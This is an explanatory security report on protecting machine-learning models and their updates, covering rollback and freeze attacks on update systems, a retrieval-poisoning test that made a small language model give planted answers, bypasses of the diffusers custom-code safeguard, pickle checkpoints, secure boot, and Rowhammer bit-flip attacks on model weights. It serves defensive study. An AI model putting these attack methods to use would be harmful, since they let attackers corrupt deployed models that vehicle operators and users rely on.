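The replay attacks exploit the Director's reliance on the car's reports. Each report contains a number that should never be reused, and the Director rejects any report whose number it has already received. An attacker can get round this by intercepting a report and delivering it later. Because the Director hasn't received that number before, it accepts the outdated report and may choose the wrong files.

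An attacker can roll a computer back without a stolen key if the manufacturer omits two of the optional features: raising the version number whenever a repository changes a signed list, and including a release counter for each file. Either feature would block this attack. A manufacturer might omit both so that it can switch freely between two versions it considers equivalent, and would have little reason to suspect that the omissions interact.

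According to one part of the paper, 69 of the 72 searches finished, but another part mentions six that ran out of time. The results table marks three as unsettled, including whether an attacker inside the car who has no keys can roll back a secondary. The researchers presume that this is impossible but have no proof.

The model is also simplified, with one primary, two secondaries and no delegation. The researchers found no complete, freely available implementation of Uptane to attack, so a manufacturer's product could be safer than the model or have faults of its own. This limits how far the results apply to any particular car, but gaps in the standard are still worth fixing because each manufacturer might fill them differently.

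### Has Uptane changed since?

Lorch and colleagues reported their findings to Uptane's standards group, which accepted them. They wrote that the conflicting guidance on missing time messages needed clarification, and they worked with the group on changes to its documents. They write that version 2.1 already prevents the two replay attacks. This is probably because that version recommends, but does not strictly require, that the Director check the time in each report. When the paper appeared, the freeze attack was still an open issue on the project's public list.

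Uptane 2.1.0 was still the latest version on Uptane's list in June 2026. Uptane's *Changelog* (2023) describes it as a minor release that consists largely of clearer wording. The group edits its working text between releases but does not consider the changes adopted until the next release, so a fix for the freeze attack may exist in draft. The official text still allows a computer to compare expiry dates with "the most recent securely attested time", which could be weeks old.

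The present standard already allows a manufacturer to require full verification on every computer powerful enough for it, include both optional version numbers, and treat a missing time message as a failed update that triggers an alarm. Treating a missing time message as a failure lets an attacker stop updates by blocking those messages, but anyone able to do that could probably block the update itself.

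### The Raspberry Pi tests

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis sent nine hostile updates to a Raspberry Pi. Their test gives a rough idea of the resources such checks use on a cheap computer. The updates carried documents and a search index instead of weights. The device answered questions without network access by finding the three closest passages in a collection of 950, taken from 28 articles, and giving them to a small language model.

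Each update had one signed manifest. It contained the usual file hashes, plus an identifier for the collection, a sequence number that had to increase with every release, an expiry time, the name of the signing key, and details of the embedding model, which converts text into numbers for the search. The researchers compared a basic verifier, which checked only signatures and hashes, with a layered one that also used the other fields.

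| Hostile update | Basic verifier | Check that rejected it in the layered verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Older version | Accepted | Sequence number |
| Current version, issued again | Accepted | Sequence number |
| Expired version | Accepted | Expiry time |
| Version for another embedding model | Accepted | Compatibility |
| Signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Revocation |
| Signed with a revoked key but naming the current one | Accepted | Signature with the named key |
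| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | List of trusted keys |
| Altered passage | Rejected | Hash |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Hash |

The layered verifier rejected all nine, and its median time on a good update was 4.55 milliseconds, compared with 4.53 for the basic one. The difference is too small to mean much, since an earlier series of 20 basic checks had a median of 4.4 milliseconds and a maximum of 6.4. The extra checks only compare a few short values, so they should take no longer for a vision model or a huge language model. Hashing will take longer as the files grow, but both verifiers have to do it.

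The results show that the checks worked and that signatures alone leave these gaps. But the score of nine out of nine doesn't measure what share of real attacks the layered verifier would stop, because the researchers chose the attacks and wrote the verifier, and most of the attacks test one particular check.

Nobody tested a freeze attack, in which a newer update exists but the device never receives it. The closest test to a mix-and-match attack used an update with an index from a different build. Even the basic verifier rejected this update, because a single manifest covered both the passages and the index. If they had separate manifests, as the weights and the planner do, the result could have been different.

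The test includes an update that was signed with a revoked key but named the current one, because the researchers' first layered verifier accepted it. The device held two keys, the current one and an older one that the publisher had revoked. The verifier checked whether the signature matched either key, then checked whether the key named in the manifest had been revoked. An attacker with the old key could sign an update and write the current key's name in the manifest. The verifier would accept it because the signature matched the old key and the named key had not been revoked.

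The researchers found the mistake during a review, corrected it and repeated all the update tests. The corrected program looks up the named key, rejects it if it is revoked, and accepts a signature only from that key. The bug shows that checks can each work correctly and still fail together if they examine different keys. It also undermined revocation when it matters most, which is when a thief still has the old key.

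Neither verifier could detect the false passages in a tenth update, which was signed with the publisher's current key. The researchers had written five such passages for each of 30 questions that the system had previously answered correctly. After the update, it answered none correctly. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15, and gave another wrong answer to one. The false passages repeated the wording of the questions, so they made up an average of 2.9 of the three search results given to the language model.

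Further checks on the answers together reduced the number of successful planted answers only from 14 to 13. One check compared each answer with the retrieved passages, but the planted answers matched because those passages were false too. In a model update, the harm would be in the weights, where a version number or expiry date would not reveal it either.

### Keeping a clock and a version record

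The layered verifier depends on several conditions that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis list but did not test. Two matter especially for a robot that is often offline. It must have roughly the right time, and it must keep a record of the latest version that nobody can reset.

Without a trustworthy clock, the robot can still reject release 41 by its number, but it can't detect that someone is withholding release 43. A cheap board may lose the time when its battery runs flat and restart with a past date, which makes expired files look valid. If the clock is years ahead instead, the robot rejects every good update, which is safer but still a nuisance.

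Earlier versions of Uptane described a time server for this purpose. Uptane (2022) removed it in version 2.0.0 and left manufacturers to choose a reliable time source. Such a server can sign the current time together with a random number that the robot has just sent. An attacker then can't reuse an old answer, because it contains a different random number. The attacker can still block the answer, so the robot needs a rule for what to do when none arrives.

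An offline robot can at least work out the earliest possible current date. If the manifest for release 42 was signed on 1 June, the robot can refuse to set its clock any earlier. This helps when a flat battery resets the clock, but it doesn't end a freeze, because the earliest possible date moves forward only when the robot receives something newly signed, which the attacker is blocking.

Some robots receive updates only when a technician brings them on a memory stick. If visits are 90 days apart, each manifest has to stay valid for more than 90 days, or it will expire before the next one arrives. Anyone who can swap the stick for an older one can then hide release 43 for about three months without triggering an alarm. The stick also carries notices of revoked keys, so the same swap can hide those. The publisher could shorten this period by having the technician compare the robot's version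 number with one received separately, for example by phone.

The publisher also has to decide what the robot does once its information has expired. If the robot stops driving, an attacker can disable a whole fleet by blocking its updates. It is usually better for the robot to keep running release 42, report the problem and perhaps drive more slowly, unless the publisher knows that release 42 is dangerous.

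The version record also needs protection. If the robot keeps the number 42 in an ordinary file, someone with access to its disk can change the number to 40, and the robot will then accept release 41 as an upgrade. Restoring an old backup has the same effect by accident. Some security chips provide a safer place for the number, a hardware counter that can only go up. A factory reset must not reset this counter, and a replacement computer needs a recent record before it goes into the robot. Uptane requires manufacturers to install recent signed files on each computer for this reason.

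A sudden loss of power can also leave the recorded release number wrong. If the robot raises the number to 43 and its battery fails before it finishes installing release 43, it restarts with release 42 and a record of 43. The layered verifier in the Raspberry Pi tests accepts only higher numbers, so it would reject a second copy of release 43. Uptane's rule also accepts an equal number, so the robot could try again. Updating the record only after installation avoids this problem, but a power failure just before the robot writes the new number would leave it running release 43 with a record of 42. An attacker could then offer it release 42 again, at least under Uptane's rule. The robot should therefore correct its record at every start, before it considers any update. Falling back to an earlier release after a failed update needs its own exception to the version rule.

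The same rule applies to the publisher. If release 43 turns out to be worse than release 42, the publisher can't resend release 42, because the robots would reject it. Instead, the publisher has to sign the old weights and the old planner together as release 44.

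## How integrity checks are bypassed and how the gaps are closed

Suppose the robot has downloaded release 44, and the release's signature, hashes, version numbers and expiry dates all pass the robot's checks. These checks protect the robot only if it loads the same bytes it checked and the program that checked them is intact. An attacker who breaks either condition doesn't need to forge a signature or find a weakness in SHA-256.

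### The gap between checking and loading

A simple updater opens the weights file, hashes it and compares the result with the manifest. The loader then opens the file again and copies the weights into memory. Anyone who can replace the file between the two readings can make the robot run weights that were never checked. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. It arises because the loader reopens the file by name, and a file with the same name may no longer have the same contents.

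The gap between checking a file and loading it can last for weeks. If the robot verifies release 44 only when the file arrives, it loads the file every morning after that without rechecking it. Hashing the file at every start shortens the gap to about a second, but the program still reads the file twice, once to hash it and once to load it, and the file can change between the two reads.

Memory mapping can hide a second read of a file. Many loaders, including the usual one for safetensors, map the file so that the program can use it as if it were already in memory. The operating system reads each part from disk when the program first needs it, and may later drop that part and read it again. A program can therefore hash a mapped file and then use weights that were read from disk again after the hash was computed.

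One way to close the gap is to copy the file into memory that no other program can write to, hash the copy, and load the weights from it. This briefly requires room for a second copy of the model, which is trivial for a few megabytes but hard for a terabyte. The other way is to check each block whenever the system reads it from disk. Linux can do this with dm-verity, which keeps a hash tree for a whole read-only section of the disk. If a block doesn't match the tree, the loader gets an error instead of the data.

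Servers with GPUs have a further gap. A server typically hashes the weights on its main processor and then sends them to the GPU, so a change made in transit goes unnoticed. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* proposes hashing them on the GPU instead, and claims that this eliminates the gap. But according to the paper's own list of capabilities, the design offers faster hashing on present hardware, while tamper-proof verification has to wait for TDX Connect, an Intel technology that extends a protected virtual machine to the GPU. Without it, hostile software in control of the server could probably alter the weights after the check or report a false result.

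### The flaws in Hugging Face diffusers

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for running models that generate images, video and sound. A model's repository can include its own Python code, which could do anything on the computer that loads it, so Diffusers is supposed to block such code unless the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. In 2026, researchers reported several ways to bypass this block. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that the library is downloaded about seven million times a month, though this doesn't measure how often users encounter a malicious model.

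One of the flaws was a race condition. Diffusers downloaded the configuration file and checked whether it called for custom code. It then downloaded all the files in a second request and read the configuration again from there. By default, both requests fetched the newest version. If someone changed the repository between them, the check passed on a harmless configuration and the library ran the custom code that the new one called for. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds, while the project's advisory, *PYSEC-2026-2446* (OSV, 2026), gives about 0.5.

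A gap that short protects a single user fairly well, but not a large group. Suppose 10,000 computers a day download a popular model for the first time, at random moments. On average, 0.035 of them are in a 0.3-second gap at any instant, so about one change in 30 would affect at least one of them.

Zaban and Shani of the security company Zafran trace every variant to a gap between check and use, but most of the variants did not depend on timing.

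| What happened | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|
| The repository changed between two requests. | Both requests return the same version. |
| The loader turned an empty setting into a file name, and ran a file of that name. | The check and the loader recognise custom code by the same rule. |
| The code came from a second repository, but the check searched the first one's list of files. | The check covers the repository that supplies the code. |
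| The model came from a local folder and the code from an online repository. | Every load passes through the download function. |
| A local folder contained the custom code itself. | Every load passes through the download function. |

The file-name flaw would have been hard for a user to notice because there was "nothing suspicious in the config", according to the advisory in the GCVE vulnerability database.

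OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), the advisory on the last three flaws in the table, explains that they occurred because the check was inside the download function, so any route that avoided the function also avoided the check. Version 0.38.0, released on 30 April or 1 May depending on the source, moved the check to a function that custom code has to pass through just before it runs. The library now stops with an error if the user hasn't allowed the code.

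Before that repair, users could prevent the race by downloading a model first and loading it from disk, or by requesting an exact version by its identifier. But loading from a local folder skipped the trust check. For people who could not upgrade immediately, the advisory recommended searching the folder for unexpected Python files, which amounts to comparing it with a manifest by hand.

Further repairs followed version 0.38.0. According to Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 0.41.0 determines the repository's version once, at the start of loading. Otherwise, even with the check in the right place, the configuration and the weights could come from different versions. Version 0.42.1, released on 27 October, fixed another way around trust_remote_code, this time in how the library finds the program for each component of a model. A single check is easier to maintain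 than several, but the developers still have to find every route that leads to running code.

Zaban and Shani also reported a fault in transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. After a user approves a repository's code, the library sometimes fetches the newest version of that code instead of the version it identified at the start. It prints a warning but still runs the new code. Since the user approved a different version, the library should stop and ask again.

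### Files that the signature leaves out

A loader can read files that the integrity check did not cover, such as code from a second repository. On the robot, the signed manifest might list the weights and the configuration, while the loader also reads a preprocessing script from a neighboring folder and a settings file left by a technician. Changing either of these can change what the robot detects without modifying any signed file.

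The publisher can look for files that the loader opens but the manifest omits by recording every file opened during a normal start and comparing that record with the manifest. The record will miss any file not opened during that start, such as a script that runs only after an error.

A sandbox that lets the loader read only the verified files and its own program is more reliable. If the manifest omits a file the model needs, the model fails to load in the publisher's tests and someone corrects the manifest. On the robot, the sandbox prevents the loader from reading unexpected files. It must also block network access, or the loader could fetch missing components from the internet.

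Some loaders convert the model for the device's chip and save the converted copy to use at later starts. The publisher's manifest does not list this copy, so it needs its own protected hash.

### Two programs that read one file differently

A check can also fail when two programs interpret the same bytes differently. For example, a ZIP archive can contain two files called config.json. If the checking program examines the first and the loader uses the second, the check has no effect. Safetensors headers can have a similar problem, because the format forbids two tensors with the same name but its documentation warns that some parsers may not enforce the rule. The early safetensors code that Trail of Bits examined also tolerated extra data in a file, so someone could make a file that one program read as weights and another read as something else.

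Comparing hashes avoids this problem because a hash covers every byte, regardless of how a program interprets it. Checks that depend on interpreting a file's contents, such as a scan for malicious code or a test of tensor shapes, are vulnerable. Suppose the publisher scans a contractor's adapter, finds nothing wrong and signs it. If the robot's loader interprets the file differently from the scanner, the publisher has signed something it never examined. The revoked-key bug in the Raspberry Pi verifier was a similar mismatch.

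Parsing the file only once closes this gap. A strict parser rejects files with duplicate names or leftover bytes, and every later step uses the parser's result instead of reading the file again. The publisher can also rewrite the adapter by loading the contractor's file, saving the tensors to a new file with its own software, and then testing and signing the new file. This removes anything hidden between or after the tensors, but not harmful values in the weights.

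### Checkpoints that can run code

For years, most PyTorch checkpoints used pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and some instructions call Python functions named in the file. This makes it easy to restore complicated objects, but it also lets whoever wrote the file choose the functions. Opening a checkpoint can therefore run an attacker's program before the loader copies any weights.

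Pickle makes every gap between check and use more serious because loading a pickle file can run code. An attacker who swaps a checkpoint after the check controls the robot's model. If the checkpoint is a pickle file, they can also do whatever the loader's program is allowed to do on the robot's computer, which may include changing the checks on later updates. Some defences also act too late to prevent this. For example, *Sentry* hashes the weights after they reach the GPU, but by then a malicious pickle file has already run its code.

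PyTorch has a restricted mode for loading model files that permits only a short list of functions, and version 2.6 made it the default in 2025. Earlier versions of this mode had a flaw that let a malicious file run code. A file format with no instruction for calling functions is safer because it doesn't depend on such a restriction working correctly.

Safetensors is such a format, although a bug in the parser could still let an attacker run code. For instance, a parser that doesn't check a length given in the header might write past the end of its allocated memory. The format also doesn't protect the files stored alongside the weights. Attackers could have exploited the diffusers flaws even if every weight had been in safetensors, because the malicious code was in separate Python files. Chat templates also need care because they are small programs that the runtime executes for each conversation.

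### Secure boot

All these repairs depend on the checking program, which an attacker who controls the robot could replace with one that approves everything. Something the attacker can't change therefore has to check the program before it starts. Having the program check its own hash would not help, because the attacker's version would skip that step.

Secure boot starts from a root of trust, which is hardware or fixed code that every later check assumes to be correct. On the delivery robot, the chain to the model might work like this:

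1. At power-on, the processor runs a short program that the chip maker built permanently into the chip. The chip also holds the hash of the robot maker's public key.
2. This program checks the signature on the bootloader, which starts the operating system, and runs it only if the signature is valid.
3. The bootloader checks the core of the operating system in the same way.
4. The operating system checks the part of the disk that contains the updater, the model loader and their libraries against a signed hash tree.
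5. The loader checks the manifest and the weights.

A chain that ends at step 3 or 4 protects the software but not the model. The robot would start a genuine loader, which would then load any weights it found. The rules against rollback have to cover the whole chain, including the loader.

Secure boot needs little computing power. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a survey of machine learning on microcontrollers, the small chips in sensors and appliances, which found secure boot practical on these chips but considered encrypted connections too demanding. The view on encrypted connections seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since many microcontrollers already use them.

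### Measured boot and attestation

Secure boot stops the wrong program from starting, but it gives the publisher no evidence of what is running on a distant robot. Measured boot provides a record. Before each stage starts the next, it hashes the next stage and sends the hash to a register in a security chip. Software can't write a value of its choice to this register. It can only extend it:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

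Here, m is the hash of the next stage, ‖ joins two values end to end, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The final value depends on every stage and on their order. By the time a malicious loader starts, its hash is already in the register. To hide it, the loader would have to find further values of m that produce the expected final value, which is infeasible with a sound hash function.

In attestation, the security chip signs a statement of what the device has loaded. The publisher's server sends the robot a new random number, and the chip signs it together with the register's value so that an old response can't be reused. The server checks the signature and compares the register's value with the correct one for release 44. If the response is wrong or missing, the operator can keep the robot in its depot.

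Attestation covers the model only if the loader adds the manifest's hash to the register before loading the weights. The server also needs a list of every acceptable register value, which means twelve values for a fleet with three approved loaders and four approved models.

Attestation shows what a device loaded, but *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes et al., 2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee what the device computes afterwards. The register still has the expected value if the genuine loader has a bug or if someone later alters the weights in memory.

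### Faults that make a processor skip a check

Secure boot relies on the processor executing instructions correctly. An attacker with physical access to the hardware can interfere with this through fault injection, which briefly disturbs the chip, for example by dropping its supply voltage. If the disturbance disrupts the signature check, the chip may run an unsigned program even though the boot code has no bug.

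In *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023*, a talk at the Black Hat conference, Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues showed how they used voltage faults to bypass secure boot on a Tesla's entertainment system. They attacked the root of trust for secure boot, a security processor inside the system's AMD chip. They could then run their own software, and their changes survived restarts and updates. They also extracted a key that identifies the car to Tesla's internal network. They called the flaw unpatchable because a full repair requires new hardware. Later in 2023, three of them reported using voltage faults to take control of Tesla's Autopilot computer, which is closer to the case of a robot's vision model.

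Chip makers can add sensors that detect a voltage dip, and programmers can repeat an important comparison so that one fault isn't enough. These measures make an attack harder but don't rule it out. A work by Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi, cited by Kiri and colleagues, is about using several faults to defeat such protections.

The publisher can also limit what an attacker gains from one robot by giving each robot its own secret keys, none of which can sign updates. Someone who takes a robot apart can then change that robot but not the rest of the fleet.

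### VECODI and proof of which model ran

A robot with a genuine loader and the right weights can still report a false answer if hostile software changes the result afterwards. VECODI, a design for microcontrollers, ties each answer to the model and program that produced it.

Kiri and colleagues built it on a board whose Arm processor has a feature called TrustZone-M. This divides the chip into a Secure World, for keys and other critical code, and a Normal World for everything else. Software in the Normal World can't read or change the Secure World's memory. The Secure World on this board has 64 KB of working memory, too little for the 76 KB image-recognition model in the tests. Running the model there would also have brought almost 35,000 lines of code into the most trusted part of the chip. VECODI adds about 1,500 lines instead. It keeps the model in the Normal World's memory, and the Secure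 World controls who can access it:

1. The model's provider installs the model and the program that runs it, and the Secure World stores a hash of both.
2. Before the model's first use, the Secure World computes the hash again and refuses to continue if it differs. It blocks other software from the memory that holds the model and the program.
3. For each answer, the Secure World switches off interrupts, the signals that let other software take over the processor, and starts the program. The program reads the sensor and runs the model without a break.
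4. The Secure World blocks access to the memory again and signs a proof that covers the program, the model's identifier, a request counter, the settings and the answer.

Anyone with the device's public key can then check that the answer came from a complete run of that program with that model on that device. They don't need to see the camera image, which may show people who haven't agreed to be seen. The counter reveals when someone resends an old proof. But a harmful model can still give harmful answers with valid proofs, because the proof verifies which model ran, not whether its answer was right.

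An answer took 1,161.76 milliseconds with VECODI and 1,160.93 without it, a difference of 0.07 per cent. Signing the proof takes another 230 milliseconds, about a fifth as long as the answer itself. Kiri and colleagues leave this out of the comparison because any other secure design would also have to sign its answers. That is fair when comparing secure designs, but adding VECODI to a device that doesn't sign its answers today would also add the signing time. A shared secret key would make signing faster, but then anyone able to check a proof could also forge one.

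In the tests, the board blocked attempts to read the protected weights and overwrite the program. It also rejected a repeated request, a request over the permitted limit, and one with a false model identity. The researchers tested each type of attack once, so the results show that the mechanism works but do not measure how well it would resist a persistent attacker.

VECODI assumes that secure boot works, that the Secure World's code has no vulnerabilities, and that the provider's program reads the sensor correctly. Kiri and colleagues do not claim that it stops fault injection, which includes the Tesla attack, or attacks that only prevent the device from answering.

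The paper's pseudocode compares the hash before it blocks other software from the memory, which could leave a small gap between check and use. The chip has a single core, so other software could exploit the gap only through an interrupt or a direct transfer into memory, and the paper mentions switching off interrupts only while the model runs. The actual program may already prevent this, but blocking access before computing the hash would remove the doubt.

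Switching off interrupts also prevents the processor from responding to anything else while it works on an answer. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 1.7 metres during one answer. VECODI therefore suits a separate sensor module better than the chip that controls the brakes.

### Loading only what passed the check

A loader can avoid most of these failures by doing things in a fixed order. For release 44, the robot would:

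1. copy the update into memory or storage that only the updater and the loader can use;
2. check the manifest's signature, version and expiry date;
3. compare the list of files with the manifest, and reject the update if any file is missing or unlisted;
4. hash the protected copy of each file;
5. load the weights from that copy with a data-only parser, inside the sandbox.

The robot has to copy the files out of its download folder before verifying them. Otherwise, someone could change them after they were verified but before they were copied.

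The loader should also fail closed, rejecting the update unless every check clearly passes. Programs often fail open by accident. For example, code might treat an unsigned model as one that predates signing, or log an error and continue. An attacker then only has to delete the signature or cause the error. The publisher can find such mistakes by testing the updater with faults such as a changed byte in the file, a missing signature, a full disk or a stopped clock. In each case, the robot should keep its old model and report why.

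### When refusing to run is dangerous

Rejecting an update is usually safe because the robot still has a working version. Refusing to start can have more serious consequences. A robot that won't start in the depot misses a few deliveries, but one that restarts halfway across a road after a brief power loss and rejects its only model becomes an obstacle in traffic. In a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, or 28 metres per second, suddenly shutting down the model that detects pedestrians could cause the accident the check was meant to prevent.

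Manufacturers should run the strictest checks before the vehicle moves off, when a failed check does little harm. If a check fails while the vehicle is moving, a controlled stop is safer than an immediate shutdown. The stop must not depend on the model that failed the check. The vehicle might instead use a simple distance sensor and a short program in read-only memory to reach the kerb.

Other parts of the vehicle also have to handle a refusal correctly. Kiri and colleagues give braking for pedestrians as an example of a use for models on small devices. If such a device refuses to run its model, the brake controller receives no detections, just as it would on an empty road. The controller needs to distinguish "no pedestrian" from "no answer", and slow the vehicle when there is no answer.

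Strict checks also give an attacker an easy way to stop a robot. Someone who can't forge an update may still be able to change one byte on the disk, and the robot will then fail the check and not start. A second verified copy in separate storage protects against accidents and simple sabotage, but not against someone who can damage both copies.

A failed integrity check doesn't show whether the cause was a worn-out disk or an attacker. Some operators will still want an override that lets them run the model, because accidental damage is often harmless, but an attacker would try to use the same override. A better choice for most vehicles is a small verified model that can only bring the robot to a safe place, because nobody then has to guess why the check failed. If the operator insists on an override, it should require a person beside the robot, limit the robot's speed and expire when the journey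 ends.

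## Corruption and tampering in memory after loading

A model's weights can change in memory hours after they loaded correctly. The robot computes with the copy in memory, and a change to that copy leaves the file on disk intact, so hashing the file again wouldn't reveal the problem. Attestation wouldn't either, because it covers only what the device loaded. Restarting the robot replaces the damaged copy with a good one, which repairs the model but also destroys the evidence of the damage.

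### Radiation, worn memory and faulty processors

Main memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every cell many times a second. Radiation from space, or from traces of radioactive material in the chip's casing, can flip a bit without damaging the cell, which works normally once a program writes to it again. A worn or poorly made cell may repeatedly lose its charge before the next refresh, sometimes only when the chip is hot.

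Weights are more exposed to memory corruption than most data because a running program reads them without overwriting them. A corrupted weight therefore stays until the model is reloaded, whereas a corrupted pixel soon disappears from the current camera image, which the program overwrites many times a second. A robot that restarts every morning keeps a corrupted weight for a day at most, but a server may run for months.

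A processor can also produce wrong results from correct weights. A defective or worn circuit may multiply certain numbers incorrectly without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. On the robot, unlike in training, such errors change the output but not the weights, so comparing hashes can't reveal them. The robot could run a stored test image every few minutes and compare the scores with the correct ones, but this would find only the defects that the image triggers.

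Engineers can instead check the arithmetic of every layer as it runs. For a layer that computes y = Wx + b, the publisher adds up each column of W to get a row of totals c, and adds up the biases b to get β. The outputs should then satisfy

Σ yᵢ = c · x + β.

Suppose W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), x is (5, 6) and there are no biases. Then y is (17, 39), which adds up to 56. The column totals are (4, 6), and 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 is also 56. If a faulty multiplier turns the 39 into 47, the totals no longer match. For a matrix with 4,096 rows, the extra row increases the multiplication work by about 0.02 per cent. Rounding makes the totals differ slightly even on a working chip, so the check must allow small differences and misses errors within that tolerance. The check also detects large changes to W or b in memory, as long as c and β are intact.

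### GPUHammer

An attacker who can run a program on the same hardware may be able to flip bits on purpose. In an attack called Rowhammer, the program accesses some rows of memory cells so often that neighbouring rows lose charge before their next refresh. This can change data the program has no permission to modify. Memory makers added a defence that detects heavily accessed rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but later attacks have bypassed it.

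For about a decade, Rowhammer was a problem for the main memory of computers and phones. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed it for the first time on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 graphics memory. Tests on four of the card's many memory banks produced eight bit flips. The same tests produced none on an A100, a server GPU with a different type of memory, or on a laptop's RTX 3080.

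They then used the flips against five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3. Flipping the top exponent bit of a single weight, which makes the weight enormous, cut average accuracy from 71.3 per cent to 0.08 per cent, slightly below the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing among the test's thousand categories. Flips in a weight's fraction bits changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

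The accuracy figures are the worst of 50 attempts on each model, so they don't describe a typical flip. With one of the flips, though, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99 per cent of the models' accuracy on average. The 32-bit versions of the models weren't seriously damaged, because none of the eight flips fell on a top exponent bit in them. Lin and colleagues expect a longer search to find one that does.

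The attack works only if the attacker's program takes turns with the victim's on one GPU, the victim's weights end up on a weak memory cell, and error correction is off. It fails if one customer has the whole GPU, or if the GPU gives each customer separate memory channels. A delivery robot that runs only its maker's software is therefore a less likely target than a rented server.

### What error-correcting memory catches

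Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores a few check bits with each word of data. The usual code ensures that any two valid words, check bits included, differ in at least four bits. If one bit flips, the stored word differs from the right word in one bit and from any other valid word in at least three, so the hardware restores the right one. If two bits flip, the stored word may differ from several valid words in two bits each, so the hardware detects the error but cannot determine which word to restore.

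Three bit flips can leave a stored word one bit away from a different valid word. The error-correcting hardware then flips a fourth bit to match that word, records a routine correction and returns the wrong data.

ECC would have corrected all the flips in GPUHammer, since each was the only one in its row. On the A6000, ECC uses about 6.5 per cent of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent in the tests. Owners can switch it on, but it is usually off in systems with such cards. After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised enabling it. AMD, in its notice *GPUHammer*, recommends a similar feature on its own GDDR6 cards and states that the feature will either fix or report the corruption.

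### GPUThor and newer GPUs

That advice held for about a year. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported between 73,000 and 378,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off on four NVIDIA workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, compared with 16 in GPUHammer. With so many flips, some inevitably fall in the same word. The researchers counted 387 words with two flips and two with three, most of them on the A5000.

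Those counts assume that the hardware protects every 16 bytes of data with one check byte, a layout the researchers take from earlier analyses. Correcting every single-bit flip and detecting every double flip in 16 bytes requires nine check bits, one more than this layout provides, so the real layout may differ and the counts are estimates.

The test with ECC switched on is better evidence. It produced 94 errors that the memory detected but could not correct, about one an hour, and one that it silently turned into a wrong value. The researchers could run this test only on the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let them enable ECC. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it reports that the attack defeats ECC on all four cards.

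After the GPU detects a double flip, it takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the running program, which keeps using the wrong data in the meantime. A model could finish an answer in that time. Lin and colleagues took control of the host computer during this delay in less than a millisecond. That attack worked only when the computer had its IOMMU turned off. The IOMMU is a unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. With the one silent error, they succeeded even with the IOMMU on.

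Both routes go through the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data lies in memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) had already shown that bit flips in these tables can give an attacker access to all of the GPU's memory and then control of the host. Such an attacker can rewrite any weight and the program that checks the weights.

In August 2026, NVIDIA updated its advice to recommend combining ECC with the IOMMU, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares each GPU, according to OSG (2026), a network of shared computers for research. NVIDIA maintains that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. "Substantially limit" seems more accurate, because the attack succeeded with the silent error, although the researchers found only one such error.

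Newer GPUs may be safer, but the evidence is limited. GPUThor caused no bit flips on cards from NVIDIA's later Ada generation, including the RTX 4090, or on the A30, a server GPU. However, the researchers tested only one gigabyte of memory on each card and used a method developed for older cards, so a method designed for the newer ones might succeed. The latest types of GPU memory correct errors inside the memory chip, which makes attacks harder but hides single flips from operators who count errors.

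### An attack that works without the weights

Most earlier attacks on models start by choosing the bits whose flips would do the most damage, which requires a copy of the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but the robot's publisher keeps its own private. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) shows that this secrecy protects less than it seems to. The paper's attack, CoarseHammer, needs no weights, training data or test data, but it assumes that the attacker has an ordinary program on the same machine and has worked out the model's architecture, meaning its layers and tensor shapes.

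CoarseHammer exploits a side effect of quantization. A quantized network stores most weights as 8-bit whole numbers but keeps a few small tensors at higher precision to preserve accuracy. In image networks these are the biases, and in language models they are mainly the normalization weights, which keep the numbers passing between layers in a sensible range.

If an 8-bit weight has a scale of 0.002, flipping its top bit changes it by 128 × 0.002, or 0.256. If a 32-bit bias has a scale of 0.0001, flipping the bit worth 2³⁰ changes it by about 107,000. The network adds the bias to every output of one channel, so that channel stays at its upper or lower limit regardless of the camera image.

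Random flips across a quantized model rarely cause this, because most land in the 8-bit tensors, which hold at least 90 per cent of the bits in the study's six smaller networks. CoarseHammer targets the small tensors and can use a flip in any of their bits. In tests that assumed every chosen flip would succeed, at least 81.5 per cent of runs on each of ten models reduced the model to chance accuracy. Successful runs typically needed 24 flips or fewer. Four of the models were language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights.

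Accepting any bit also makes the attack practical on memory with few weak cells, because many more positions are suitable. With one weak cell per 100 million bits and a gigabyte of memory to choose from, the chance of finding a suitable cell was 0.26 per cent when the attack needed one particular bit of the model, and at least 94.8 per cent when it could use any bit in the target tensors.

The researchers also carried out the attack on a desktop PC that ran the models from its main memory. All four language models fell to a median accuracy equal to chance on a test with four options per question, and ResNet50 fell from 96.1 to 21.6 per cent. They did not try the attack on a GPU, but even the least affected card in the GPUThor tests had about nine flips per million bits with ECC off, so a lack of weak cells would not prevent a GPU version from working. ECC should make CoarseHammer much harder,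 because it corrects any flip that is the only one in its word.

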